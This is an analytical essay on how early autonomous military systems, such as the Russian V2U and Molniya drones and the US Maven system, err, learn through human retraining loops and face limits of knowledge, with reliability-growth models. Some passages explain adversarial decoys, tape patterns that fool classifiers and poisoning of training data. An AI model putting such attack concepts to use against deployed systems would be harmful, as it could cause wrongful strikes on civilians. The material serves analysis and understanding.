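# Learning curves and the limits of knowledge in early autonomous military systems

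## What early autonomous military systems are and how they learn

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have had a few such weapons for decades, mostly for defence against missiles and aircraft. The war between Russia and Ukraine has brought newer ones into use, including cheap drones that carry a small computer and a neural network trained on battlefield images. Some of these drones' mistakes come from broken parts, and others from scenes that the software's makers did not prepare it for. The rate of mistakes tends to fall as people find the causes and correct them. Engineers plot that fall as a learning curve, which shows performance or failure rate against accumulated experience.

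A learning curve means little unless the reader knows which system it describes, what counts as a mistake, and who or what is learning.

### Written rules, trained models and advice

The older weapons follow written rules. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system and the US Navy's Aegis combat system can, under defined conditions, engage targets without a person triggering each shot. ARI, an American policy group, describes their software as deterministic IF-THEN code, in which a given input yields a given output and an engineer can trace why. Both systems have had fatal accidents, but investigators could follow the software's logic afterwards. If a rule turns out to be bad, engineers can find and rewrite it.

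The software aboard newer drones instead learns from examples. Developers give a neural network many labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output, until the outputs mostly match the labels. Developers don't write rules for identifying a tank, so they can't trace a mistake to a faulty line of code. One military use of these networks is automatic target recognition, which detects and classifies possible targets in sensor data.

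Recognition often comes with terminal guidance, in which a weapon steers itself over the last stretch to a target that a person has already chosen. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) gives a first-hand account of a test of one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which dozens of Ukrainian units already use. A pilot flew it by hand and selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash on his monitor confirmed the lock, he let go of the stick and the drone flew itself to the car. The onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres. Its makers trained its neural network on hours of combat footage.

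Terminal guidance can work without recognising objects, though. The Russian Molniya is a mass-produced attack drone made of foam and plywood. Its standard software follows a high-contrast moving shape once the operator has locked on to it, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Because this kind of tracker does not classify objects, it cannot confuse a tank with a tractor, but it can lose the shape or switch to a different one. The drone is also cheap enough to use in bulk. Reports put Molniya-2 launches at about 2,200 in September 2025 alone.

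Decision-support systems are software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but does not fire weapons, leaving the decision to people. The most prominent is the Maven Smart System, which the US military has been developing since 2017, at first to search drone video. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, cites an American intelligence official who said that computer vision raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, Anthropic's large language model, raised it to 5,000. These figures do not measure how many of the targets were correct or how long anyone looked at each one.

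*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* shows where errors can enter. It was published by Airwars, a watchdog group that investigates and archives claims of civilian harm from military action, and it describes an invented strike using technology that Airwars says is in use. A phone comes into a watched area. Software translates a text message from it as "launching soon", but the analyst cannot read the dialect and the duty translator is away. Another program gives the phone's owner a score of seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy army, which is just enough to classify him as a member. The analyst has three minutes, skips part of the evidence and confirms. A person formally made the decision, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it, contributed a good deal to it. The story is fiction with a critical purpose, so it cannot show how often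 this happens.

### What is in use in late 2026

People still make most of the decisions. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer writing in August, found that American military AI consists mostly of narrow tools for processing data, and that most of the small camera-guided drones in Ukraine are only as effective as their pilots. Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame writes in Salon that there are no reliable counts, but that drones with autonomous functions appear to be a small percentage of the millions both sides have deployed. Ukraine's defence ministry requires a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. Russian officials also speak of human control, but they mean the ability to alter, limit or deactivate a system, and they do not emphasise having a person check each target.

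Russia and Ukraine are both testing drones that choose what to hit. On 6 July 2026 an experimental version of the Molniya exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation that drew on Ukrainian experts and officials, an operator programs in a location such as a petrol station and the drone picks its own aim point there, such as a propane tank. The drone had no antenna through which anyone could have intervened. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been Ukraine's defence minister, said in July that Ukraine had used a drone in occupied Crimea that chooses its own targets, but had not mass-produced it.

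Automatic target recognition still causes a significant number of errors, according to Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, cited in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (December 2026).

### The V2U

The Russian V2U is perhaps the closest to full autonomy of any weapon in repeated combat use, if the reports are right. It is a loitering munition, a drone that can circle in search of a target before diving on it, and it carries a warhead of about three kilograms. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, the HUR, says the V2U first appeared at an event in Kazan in September 2024. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates its first known combat use to February 2025. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes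 the HUR's central claim, that the V2U has an "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence".

The hardware is at least consistent with the claim. Captured examples contain a good camera, an Nvidia computing module able to run a neural network, and a drive that probably holds pictures of the terrain. Software can compare these pictures with the camera image when jamming blocks satellite navigation. Early examples also had a mobile-phone modem that let a pilot fly the drone by hand. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who inspects captured drones, wrote in September 2025 that he had found a third one without a modem or any other communication link. Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026) ("Threat of the future") repeated his remark after a V2U hit an industrial area of Kharkiv on 1 January 2026.

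A missing modem is good evidence that nobody steered the drone after launch, but much weaker evidence about how it selects a target, since a weapon with no radio could also be flying to fixed coordinates. CSIS reports that the V2U runs a trained YOLOv5 network, a widely used object detector, and recognizes objects by contrast, shape and motion rather than by semantic classification. That is a little puzzling, because YOLOv5 normally assigns a category to each object it detects. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says more cautiously that the drone could find and engage Ukrainian forces by itself if its developers have trained the models effectively.

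According to Beskrestnov, seven V2Us formed a circle over the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025, then dived on vehicles near a parcel depot and on people at a nearby market. John Hardie suggests in Long War Journal that the software may not reliably distinguish certain civilian targets from military ones. He also says the developers may have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets because soldiers on both sides often drive them.

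### What counts as an error

The difference between Hardie's explanations matters when counting mistakes. If the software mistook shoppers for soldiers, retraining might reduce such errors. If its makers had put civilian cars on the target list, the software worked as designed and they are responsible for the wrong, and better software would only attack those cars more efficiently.

A false positive is an object that the software wrongly classifies as a target. A missed target is a real target that the software fails to identify, perhaps because of camouflage or an unusual angle. Detection software usually gives each object a confidence score, and developers who require a higher score before an attack will get fewer false positives but more missed targets.

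Other errors have little to do with classification. A weapon can have the right target but the wrong aim point, and strike a tank's mudguard or a wall next to the tank. It can fail to act, for example by not locking on to a target that the pilot has plainly marked. It can also lose navigation, meaning that it no longer has a correct estimate of its position or cannot hold a safe course to its destination. The Zaporizhzhia strike seems closest to this last type. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get round a building and exploded short of its intended target. The drone may have been well trained on propane tanks and still failed in this way.

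Some of the other drones in the Zaporizhzhia attack did not detonate at all, which may have been due to a mechanical fault or a wrong decision by the software. In a mechanical fault, such as a dead fuse, a part has departed from its design, often in a single unit, and the remedy is a new part or better inspection. A mechanically sound drone can still make a wrong decision, and every drone running the same model will tend to repeat it in the same circumstances. This is a common-mode failure, in which many units fail together because they share a flaw, and replacing parts will not fix it. Investigators cannot always tell from the wreckage which of the two occurred, because an intact warhead may mean that the fuse was bad or that the software never sent the command to fire.

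### Who does the learning

In May 2025, according to Beskrestnov, Russia was launching as many as 30 to 50 V2U drones a day and training their AI in the process. The drones very probably do not improve with each flight, because most fielded models are frozen, meaning that their parameters do not change while they are in use. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* likewise says that such drones perform tasks they have already been trained to do, and that a person must modify and train the model for new or complex environments.

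There are practical reasons for this. Training generally takes much more computing power than a module costing a few hundred dollars can supply in flight. A one-way drone also cannot find out whether it was right, because it is destroyed on impact. And a model that changed during use would no longer be the one that was tested.

So experience improves the system only if it travels through people: they record what happened, report it, diagnose the cause, label new examples, retrain the model, retest it and send out the update. Suppose that a drone classifies a burnt-out armoured vehicle as a working one and spends itself on the wreck. (Steckler gives this very distinction as an example of the judgements that autonomous drones would have to make.)

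Developers can learn from a recording of a drone's flight only if it survives the drone's destruction. A recording may survive if the drone was sending video to its pilot, but the later V2Us have no radio, so their recordings are lost with them. Removing the radio made the V2U almost impossible to jam but probably also made it harder to improve. However, CSIS also describes a reconnaissance version that lands by parachute, which its makers could use to collect footage.

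Next, someone has to notice the mistake and have someone to report it to. Ukraine has a large system for part of this. UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck* (2026) reports that all recorded drone hits go into the DELTA combat system and that specialists from Brave1, a defence-technology cluster, verify them, more than 257,000 in October 2026 alone. But these records cover only hits, so they leave out a drone that flew past a working tank. Rejecting a strike on a wreck during verification also doesn't, by itself, inform the engineers who trained the model. A crew under fire may have no time to write to the manufacturer, or may not know whom to contact.

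Even if the video reaches the engineers, they still have to work out what went wrong. The training images may have included few wrecks, or many wrecks labeled "tank". The lens may have been dirty, or the pilot may have locked on to the wrong object. A few seconds of poor video may be consistent with all of these explanations, and each requires a different repair.

If the training images caused the error, people must gather pictures of wrecks and label them as wrecks. Labelling is hard because, from a distance, a vehicle abandoned yesterday can look much like a parked one, and a wrong label teaches the network the same error again. The engineers then retrain the network on the enlarged set. The new version may ignore burnt-out vehicles, as intended, but also ignore working vehicles with soot on them. This would be a regression, meaning that an update broke something that worked before.

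Retesting is supposed to catch this, but how well it does so depends largely on the type of test. In a developer's test, the maker checks whether the product works as designed, usually with its own staff. The flight that NPR watched was a developer's test, with a company pilot flying in a field outside Kyiv and a single old car as the target, with no explosive and no enemy. An operational test has typical users try the system under realistic combat conditions, so the retrained drone would have to work when ordinary soldiers flew it amid smoke, decoys, and wrecks standing among working vehicles. Because the developer will naturally test for the fault it just repaired, a model can easily pass the developer's test and then fail the operational one.

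Finally, the new parameters have to reach the drones. Those already in crates near the front keep the old version until someone updates them, and any launched before then will still attack wrecks.

Some manufacturers have tried to shorten this process. The Russian firm Kronshtadt offers Mushtra-E, which, according to CSIS, automates data intake and validation, retraining and redeployment at air bases or with units in the field, and accepts only footage from the user's own aircraft. CSIS describes the product's design but gives no combat record, and by August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

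### What makes a system early

If systems learn through this loop, age is a poor measure of their maturity. An early-generation system is one with little accumulated experience, where experience means use whose results have reached people able to change the system. A missile gains almost no experience from twenty years in storage. At 30 to 50 launches a day, the V2U would make 900 to 1,500 flights in a month. It could mature quickly if recordings came back from most of them, but if almost none came back, it might still be an early system after a year and many thousands of flights.

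Updates make a system's experience harder to count, because only some of the old version's experience carries over to the new one. The military has worked on Maven's computer vision since 2017, for example, but its language model was added recently and has a much shorter record. Moving a system to a new theatre has a similar effect even if the software stays the same, since years of footage from one landscape may prepare a model poorly for another.

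## Why a newly fielded system cannot know everything

A weapon's software relies on current sensor readings, information people stored in it before launch, and what it learned in training. All three are incomplete when the weapon enters service. Experience can close some of the gaps, but others would remain for any machine because the missing information was never available to it.

### What the sensors leave out

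A camera turns a scene into a grid of numbers, and many different scenes give the same numbers. A farmhouse with soldiers in its cellar looks the same from above as one with a family there, so software that computes its answer from the image must give the same answer for both. Suppose 70 out of 100 such houses in a sector hold soldiers. The most accurate rule is to answer "soldiers" every time, and it is wrong for 30 of the houses. More training cannot lower that figure. Statisticians call this irreducible error, though it is irreducible only for the given sensor. A person who watches the door for a day could reduce it considerably.

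Distance further limits what a system can identify. Small detectors commonly work on an image 640 pixels wide. With a 90-degree lens, the image covers a width of one kilometre at a range of 500 metres, so each pixel covers about 1.6 metres and a five-metre pickup truck spans about three pixels. That is too few to show whether the truck carries a machine gun or farm produce. A narrower lens would show the truck in more detail but cover less of the area around it.

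Rain, dust and smoke further limit what a system can see. A robotaxi can carry bulky cameras, radars and the batteries to run them, as Steckler points out, but a small expendable drone cannot. Some units in Ukraine have deliberately lowered the resolution of the images sent between drone and pilot so that the enemy is less likely to detect the drone.

### Stored information goes stale

How quickly stored information goes out of date depends on what it describes. Ten minutes after the last sighting, a vehicle that can cover 30 kilometres in an hour may be anywhere within five kilometres, an area of about 79 square kilometres. After an hour the area is about 2,800 square kilometres, because it grows with the square of the time. A loitering munition that arrives after forty minutes and relies on the original coordinates will not find the vehicle if the crew has driven off.

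Buildings change more slowly, but armies keep lists of buildings for much longer. If two in every hundred military sites pass to civilian use each year (an invented rate), about 18 percent of the entries in a ten-year-old list are wrong, even if all of them were right at first. A better image classifier doesn't fix this, because it may recognise the building correctly while the list is wrong about the building's current use.

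Navigation has the same problem. The V2U's stored pictures of the terrain are useful only while the ground looks the same, and snow, ploughing and shelling all change it. According to Steckler, vision-based navigation works poorly in low visibility and in rapidly changing surroundings. It works best on aircraft that fly high enough to match their view against plentiful satellite images, and small drones flying low have no comparable reference.

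### Finite examples and a small computer

Training prepares a model for what the examples contain or resemble. Twenty kinds of vehicle, against ten backgrounds, in six kinds of light and five kinds of weather, from eight angles and in four states of damage, make 192,000 combinations. Nobody will photograph them all, so the model has to generalise. It usually does this well for cases that fall between familiar ones, such as a tank at an angle halfway between two angles in the training set, and much less well for cases beyond them, such as a tank under a welded metal shed.

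The robotaxi company Waymo has a dataset of more than 500,000 hours of driving, recorded in the places where its cars operate. It still keeps to validated roads and employs remote operators to advise the cars in difficult situations. Steckler infers that reliability will be harder to reach in combat, where no such dataset exists. That seems right, although, as he partly acknowledges, the two standards differ. A failure rate of one trip in ten would be excellent for a cheap drone but would make a robotaxi useless.

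Armed forces also waste much of the data they could have. The manager of Project Linchpin, a US Army programme to supply trusted AI, said in 2024 that the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled. The US Navy captures only a tiny share of what its warships' sensors produce. Austin Gray of Blue Water Autonomy, a startup that builds uncrewed ships, told Steckler that such vessels are still worse than people at detecting whales and dolphins because they lack training data. Developers building a warship naturally collect pictures of ships, but the vessel will also encounter other things at sea.

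Adding the missing examples can also make a system perform worse. When developers trained autonomous vehicles on crash data, the vehicles learned evasive manoeuvres so violent that they crashed more often.

Even a network trained on ideal examples would have to fit into a small computer. Every parameter takes up memory and uses power whenever the network runs. Designers of cheap drones therefore use smaller networks than the best laboratory ones, which lowers detection performance by roughly 30 percent, by Steckler's account. The network must also run quickly. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres a second, so it travels 56 metres before a model that needs two seconds produces a result. This delay is the main obstacle to putting larger models on board that could reason about what a scene means, and systems that combine images with language remain largely in simulations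 and demonstrations. Processors for small devices are improving, so this gap may narrow faster than the others.

### Estimating what the record has missed

It may seem impossible to say how much a set of examples leaves out, since the missing cases are by definition not in it. The statistician I. J. Good published a way of doing it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on German ciphers during the Second World War. Sort the recorded cases into kinds, count the kinds that occur exactly once, and divide by the total number of cases:

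*P*(next case is of an unseen kind) ≈ *N*₁ / *n*

Here *N*₁ is the number of kinds seen once and *n* is the number of cases. If developers have 10,000 recorded scenes and 300 kinds of scene appear only once, the estimated chance that the next scene is of a new kind is 300 / 10,000, or 3 percent. Over 200 encounters, the system should meet about six situations of a new kind. The chance that it meets none is about 0.2 percent (0.97²⁰⁰), and it will more likely than not have met at least one by the twenty-third encounter.

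The formula works because the next scene should behave like one picked at random from the record. A recorded scene that had arrived last would have been new only if the record held no other scene of its kind. That is true of exactly 300 scenes, or 3 percent of the record, so the next scene should have about a 3 percent chance of being new. If kind *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the chance that case number *n* is new is the sum over all kinds of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is also the expected value of *N*₁ / *n*.

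The 3 percent is not an error rate, because a detector may handle a new kind of scene correctly and fail on a familiar one. The figure also depends on how finely analysts sort the scenes. If they treat all trucks as one kind, few scenes will have no match, but nearly every scene will if they distinguish a truck under netting at dusk in snow from the same truck at noon. The sorting has to follow differences that affect how the software performs, and developers do not always know which those are.

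More seriously, the estimate assumes that the next case comes from the same source as the earlier ones. In war it often doesn't. Units move to another front, winter comes, and the enemy changes or repaints its vehicles. The record is also skewed from the start, because drones that lose their link or carry no radio send nothing back, and those flights may well be the ones in which something unusual happened.

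Suppose that one encounter in ten now comes from a changed setting where half of the situations are new. The overall chance of a new situation is then 0.9 × 3 percent + 0.1 × 50 percent, or 7.7 percent, about fifteen in 200 encounters instead of six. The old record does not reflect this change, since its 300 scenes that appeared only once still give an estimate of 3 percent. For a weapon in a war, the Good–Turing figure is usually better treated as a minimum than as a forecast, although the true figure could be lower if the weapon moves to simpler terrain.

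### When conditions shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. It can ruin a model's performance without any change to the model. A detector might classify 98 percent of objects correctly in open fields but only 70 percent in towns. If nine-tenths of the test objects are in fields and the rest are in towns, its overall accuracy is about 95 percent. If the army then moves to a district where four-fifths of the objects are in towns, the detector's accuracy falls to about 76 percent.

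That example changes only the mixture of familiar conditions, but new objects cause a different problem. A classifier whose only categories are tanks, trucks and guns must either ignore a combine harvester or assign it to one of those categories. Its confidence score does not reliably reveal the problem, because the score reflects how well the object fits the known categories, not whether it belongs to any of them. The meaning of a familiar object can also change. Civilian pickups that look the same in images may carry mostly farmers in one district and mostly soldiers in the next.

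The clearest military case is Maven. ARI recounts that Maven's computer vision was at first trained mainly on images of Afghanistan. When the US military used it to monitor the movement of refugees in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, it was of little use, and people had to collect satellite images of Ukraine and add them to the training data. The story comes from a podcast interview with Katrina Manson, who has written a book on Maven. It is good evidence that shift happened and that people noticed, but it includes no accuracy figures, so the size of the loss is unclear.

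ARI goes further and claims that neither the operator nor the system can flag such errors in real time, which is probably too strong as a general rule. The Americans did notice such errors with Maven, and developers can add a check that raises an alarm when incoming images differ from the training set. These checks miss some cases, and they need someone able to respond. Analysts looking at refugee movements had time to see that the output made no sense, but nobody can review the output of a drone that has no radio and is two seconds from impact.

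### An enemy who wants the system to be wrong

Weather and landscape change independently of the software, but an enemy looks for the changes that harm it most. Russian and Ukrainian forces use inflatable and plywood copies of weapons, fake bunkers, smokescreens, and cloaks that hide body heat from thermal cameras. Most of these predate neural networks and also fool human observers. Other deceptions work mainly on machines, such as the cardboard boxes US Marines once hid under to get past a detection camera.

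Such tricks are dangerous for an early system because the enemy can learn from the results. Soldiers see which decoys draw fire and build more of them. If the drones carry a frozen model, a disguise that works once will keep working, and it will work against every drone with the same model. An enemy who captures a drone could, in principle, run its software in a workshop and try hundreds of disguises without risk. Testers want software to be predictable, but ARI notes that when its outputs are a reproducible function of its inputs, a skilled opponent has something to engineer against.

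One way to fool an image-recognition system is to alter the object it sees. Researchers have put pieces of tape on a stop sign in a pattern that made a system confidently classify it as a speed limit sign. A driver would still have read the sign correctly, because the pattern exploits features that the network uses and people do not. This demonstration proves that the weakness exists, but not how often soldiers could exploit it against a moving camera, in bad light, with mud on the pattern.

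Data poisoning works earlier, on the training data. An enemy who can insert or alter training examples may cause the model to classify civilian vehicles as military, or the reverse, from its first day in use. ARI warns that the error would be invisible in operation because the model would be behaving as it was trained to. Faster learning increases the danger, because a developer who retrains every week on footage from the front takes in whatever the enemy put in front of the cameras and has little time to check it.

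China is reportedly training soldiers in what it calls counter-AI warfare. According to Steckler, this includes corrupting the enemy's data, exploiting weaknesses in algorithms and striking the infrastructure that holds the data. Reports of training are evidence of China's intentions but provide little evidence that these methods work. Still, they are a reason to expect a system that worked against one opponent to perform somewhat worse against a better-prepared one.

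### What the formal limits prove

People sometimes cite two mathematical results as proof that no machine can know everything. The results do prove this in a sense, but that sense matters less in practice than it sounds.

In their 1997 no-free-lunch theorems for optimisation, Wolpert and Macready studied programs that look for the best option by trying one after another. They proved that all search methods that never repeat an option, including blind guessing, do equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the options. For example, a drone looking for a rocket launcher among a hundred map squares might check the squares near roads first. This beats random search because launchers tend to be near roads, but it would have no advantage if every arrangement of launchers were equally likely.

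In 1996, Wolpert proved a similar result for learning from examples. In a simple example, a program labels objects as targets or non-targets using three yes-or-no features: tracks, a gun barrel and a hot engine. These features allow eight possible kinds of object. The program has learned the right labels for five of them and must guess the other three, which can be labeled in eight ways. If all eight ways are equally likely, any set of guesses gets one and a half right on average, whatever the method and however well it did on the first five.

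The theorems have limited practical relevance because they treat all possible worlds as equally likely. Nearly all of those worlds are patternless noise, in which changing one pixel of an image could change its correct label from "tank" to "hospital". In the real world, similar images mostly show similar things, and vehicles cannot drive through lakes. Detectors do far better than chance on new images because their designers built some of this structure into them. The theorems therefore rule out a learner that is best in every conceivable world, but they do not limit how accurate one can be in this world. They also explain why deception works. A detector's success depends on assumptions such as "what looks like a tank is a tank", and an adversary can make that assumption false at a chosen spot by placing a plywood decoy there.

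Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2008) shows that, whatever the laws of physics, no device that observes, predicts or remembers can correctly answer every question about the world that contains it. He models such a device as something that people can set up to address a question and that ends in a yes or a no. It cannot correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" A yes is wrong because the device did not answer no, and a no is wrong because it did.

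He also proved that two devices which people can set up independently cannot both be able to infer each other's answers. For example, engineers could set one of two opposing air-defence computers to give the same answer as the other, and set the other to give the opposite answer to the first. The computers cannot both succeed. War poses a similar problem, because each side tries to predict an opponent who is predicting it. But the proof only rules out guaranteed correctness on questions about the devices' own outputs, so a detector could still find 99.9 percent of tanks. Both results apply equally to human soldiers and machines, so neither can settle whether soldiers or machines should select targets.

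### Whether intelligence can replace experience

The practical limit, then, depends partly on how much a system can infer from the little it has seen. Two writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle roughly the full range of human intellectual tasks, hold opposite views on this. Their disagreement also applies to weapons, though neither was writing about them.

In the short story *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people extract only a tiny part of the information in their observations. The story is set in a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten and dim, about one every second, and stop after a month and a half, having delivered 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. Scientists work out that the bits form a grid, which may be a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. To avoid fooling themselves, they show gifted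 students only the first 32 rows and check whether the students' theories predict the other 224. More grids arrive at ten-year intervals, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the scientists expect. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity* (2023) that the information is not there to extract. The gravitational pull between two apples half a metre apart is about ten billion times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. To measure such a force in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. More video adds little, because the twenty-first frame of a falling apple contains almost nothing new. At the end, titotal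 reveals that the apple and grass in the essay's pictures are computer graphics made without any law of gravitation in the code, so a machine that deduced one from them would have been wrong about their world.

A defender of Yudkowsky can answer that he wrote only that the machine would have relativity among its hypotheses, perhaps not as the leading one. The defender can add that the equations are short enough for a very thorough search to reach them early. This reply is fair and probably makes his sentence about the apple defensible, but it does not help a weapon much. A drone has to act on one hypothesis, and if it acts on the wrong one, it matters little that "school bus" was also on its list.

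A detail in Yudkowsky's story also favours his critic. A civilisation full of Einsteins reasons its way to two theories after the first grid, but cannot decide between them despite years of work. It can rule one out only when the second grid arrives, within 128 bits.

In *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, titotal argues that an AI's ability to get things done, like its good behaviour, will carry over poorly to situations outside its training. Developers find the faults in the tasks they test, but faults remain everywhere else. *The bullseye framework*, a later essay by titotal, illustrates this with Bobby Fischer, whose conspiracy theories had no effect on his chess. Programs mastered Go within months because they could play against themselves at machine speed. Self-driving cars took far longer than people expected, partly because developers can't speed up how often freak events happen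 on the road.

Readers raised several objections, some of them good. One argued that developers don't stop at the first version, and that by the time software runs well enough to matter, they have removed many of the bugs. That reader accepts that early versions fail and disputes only how long the early period lasts. Another, commenting on *The bullseye framework*, noted that developers would train a general AI in planning, engineering and much else, and that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 in almost every area. This objection partly applies to weapons. Their makers train them for combat, so they should have fewer gaps in recognizing a standard tank, and the worst gaps should be at the edges of the task, among parcel depots and market stalls.

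The best objection is that a capable machine would know about the gaps in its knowledge. titotal had remarked that an AI could not do a backflip in a robot body at the first attempt, however many manuals it had read. The reply was that it would then choose plans without backflips, or practise first. Similarly, a military system could hold fire when a scene looks unfamiliar and pass the decision to a person, or a commander could use it only in conditions that testers have covered. This can work for a ship's defences in open water. titotal answered that long plans involving many people include unavoidable steps that an AI cannot practise, because no data exist. War presents the same problem, since the enemy influences the conditions. If a weapon holds fire whenever a scene looks unfamiliar, the enemy can disable it by using paint to make the scene look unfamiliar.

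The drones now in use do not reason in the way either writer had in mind. A frozen detector on a $300 module does not form hypotheses or plan its own practice. More capable models may well reason better, and that could fill a good part of the gaps in a system's knowledge. How much would remain unknown depends on what kind of fact is missing.

### Facts that someone has to observe

A system can infer a fact if the fact is tied to things already known. It can infer what the far side of a tank looks like from the tank's model, and the range of a gun from its type and ammunition. If tracks lead into a wood and none lead out, a vehicle is probably still there. More intelligence helps with all of these inferences, and a strong reasoner might need very few examples.

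A newly fielded system cannot work out by reasoning alone where a particular unit is tonight. Yudkowsky notes that one additional bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that it conveys nothing about a quantity it is not correlated with. A vehicle that drove off an hour ago at up to 30 kilometres an hour could be in any of about 2,800 one-kilometre squares. If all are equally likely, finding it takes more than eleven yes-or-no answers on average, even with perfectly chosen questions. Reasoning about roads, fuel and cover might exclude 98 percent of the squares, but that would leave 56. Picking the right one takes about six more answers, which have to come from a drone, a radio intercept or a person with binoculars.

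Many of the facts that matter most in an attack concern the present: who is in the house now, whether the men beside the truck have surrendered, whether last week's headquarters has become a clinic. Past data help establish these facts only to the extent that people keep to their habits, and soldiers who know that someone is studying their habits can change them. If a commander rolls a die to choose which wood to hide in tonight, past data can't help the enemy predict the choice, so the enemy will have to search for the unit.

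## How failure rates fall with experience

People can supply some of the facts a new system lacks by using it, seeing where it fails and correcting it. For almost a century, engineers have measured how quickly such corrections improve a system, and their results tend to follow the same kind of curve. The curve fits missiles and vehicles fairly well, but nearly every assumption behind it is harder to justify for software that learns from examples.

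### From production costs to failures

The earliest of these curves dates from 1936, when Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 percent each time the number built doubled. If the first takes 100,000 hours, the second takes about 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. Wright's law, as economists now call it, concerns only cost, so a factory could halve the price of a drone without changing how often the drone attacks the wrong vehicle.

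In 1964 James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, found a similar pattern in failures during development tests of fairly complex aircraft accessories, according to *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study by a US National Research Council panel. He plotted total failures against total hours of testing on logarithmic scales, where each equal step multiplies a quantity by ten. The points fell roughly on a straight line, which means that every tenfold increase in hours multiplied total failures by about the same number. For Duane's equipment, that number was less than ten.

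The improvement came from engineers working out why a system had failed, changing the design and testing again, not from testing alone. *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a US Department of Defense handbook for people who run weapons programmes, therefore distinguishes repairs from fixes. A repair replaces a broken part with an identical one, while a fix changes the design, the manufacturing or the way people operate and maintain the system. Only fixes lower the system's failure rate, which is called reliability growth.

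### The Crow-AMSAA model

Duane's line made no allowance for chance. Larry Crow turned it into a statistical model in 1974, and the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) made the model popular, so engineers call it Crow-AMSAA. Failures arrive at random in it, but their expected number after *t* hours of use is

*N*(*t*) = *λt*ᵝ

Here *λ* sets the scale and *β* the shape. The slope of this curve at any moment is the current failure rate:

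*r*(*t*) = *λβt*ᵝ⁻¹

If *β* is 1, failures occur at a constant rate. The system is improving if *β* is less than 1 and getting worse if it is more than 1. Engineers usually quote the growth rate, *α* = 1 − *β*.

Suppose that a fleet of reusable drones fails 20 times in its first 100 flight hours and has a growth rate of 0.4. Then *β* is 0.6, *λ* is 20 / 100⁰·⁶, or about 1.26, and the fleet develops as follows:

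| Total flight hours | Expected failures so far | Current failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | one per 8 hours |
| 1,000 | 80 | one per 21 hours |
| 10,000 | 317 | one per 53 hours |
| 100,000 | 1,262 | one per 132 hours |

Failures average one per five hours over the first 100 hours, but the rate at hour 100 is already lower because most of the 20 failures came early. Each tenfold increase in total flying hours then cuts the rate by a factor of 2.5 (10⁰·⁴), and halving it takes 5.7 times the hours (2 to the power 1/0.4). From hour 100, the first halving takes 466 more hours of flying, the second about 2,600 more and the third about 15,000 more.

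A fleet can have most of its failures late even as its failure rate falls. This fleet fails 80 times in its first 1,000 flight hours and another 237 times in the next 9,000, because it flies so much more in the later period.

The table looks more precise than such a forecast can be. Analysts estimate *β* from the times at which the failures happened:

*β* ≈ *n* / Σ ln(*T* / *tᵢ*)

where *n* is the number of failures, *T* is the total hours and *tᵢ* is the time of failure number *i*. Failures that bunch near the start make the logarithms large and *β* small, as they should in a system that is improving. With 20 failures the standard error is about *β*/√*n*, or 0.13, so a 95 percent range for the growth rate runs from about 0.14 to 0.66. At the low end the fleet would still fail once every 11 hours after 10,000 hours of use, and at the high end only once every 300.

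The National Research Council panel accepts these models for planning tests and, if their assumptions hold, for tracking progress. It does not support using them for forecasts without thorough validation, which it thinks would probably show that the forecasts fail beyond the very near future.

The formula also describes the start badly, since it gives an infinite failure rate at zero hours. The Department of Defense avoids this by using a plain average for the first test phase. The formula predicts smooth improvement, but the failure rate of real equipment stays level until engineers install a fix, then drops. Likewise, a drone with a frozen model can improve only when it gets a new version, and may not improve even then.

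### Why improvement slows

Frequent faults turn up first, and fixing one lowers the failure rate a lot. The remaining faults are rarer, so each takes longer to appear, and fixing it lowers the rate less.

Edward Adams of IBM published the classic evidence in 1984, in a study of when customers should install preventive fixes for software. About a third of the faults in the products he examined would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A very small share of the faults caused most of the failures users met. IBM could detect the rare faults only because so many customers ran the same programs. Across 10,000 machines running continuously, one of these rare faults would cause about two failures a year.

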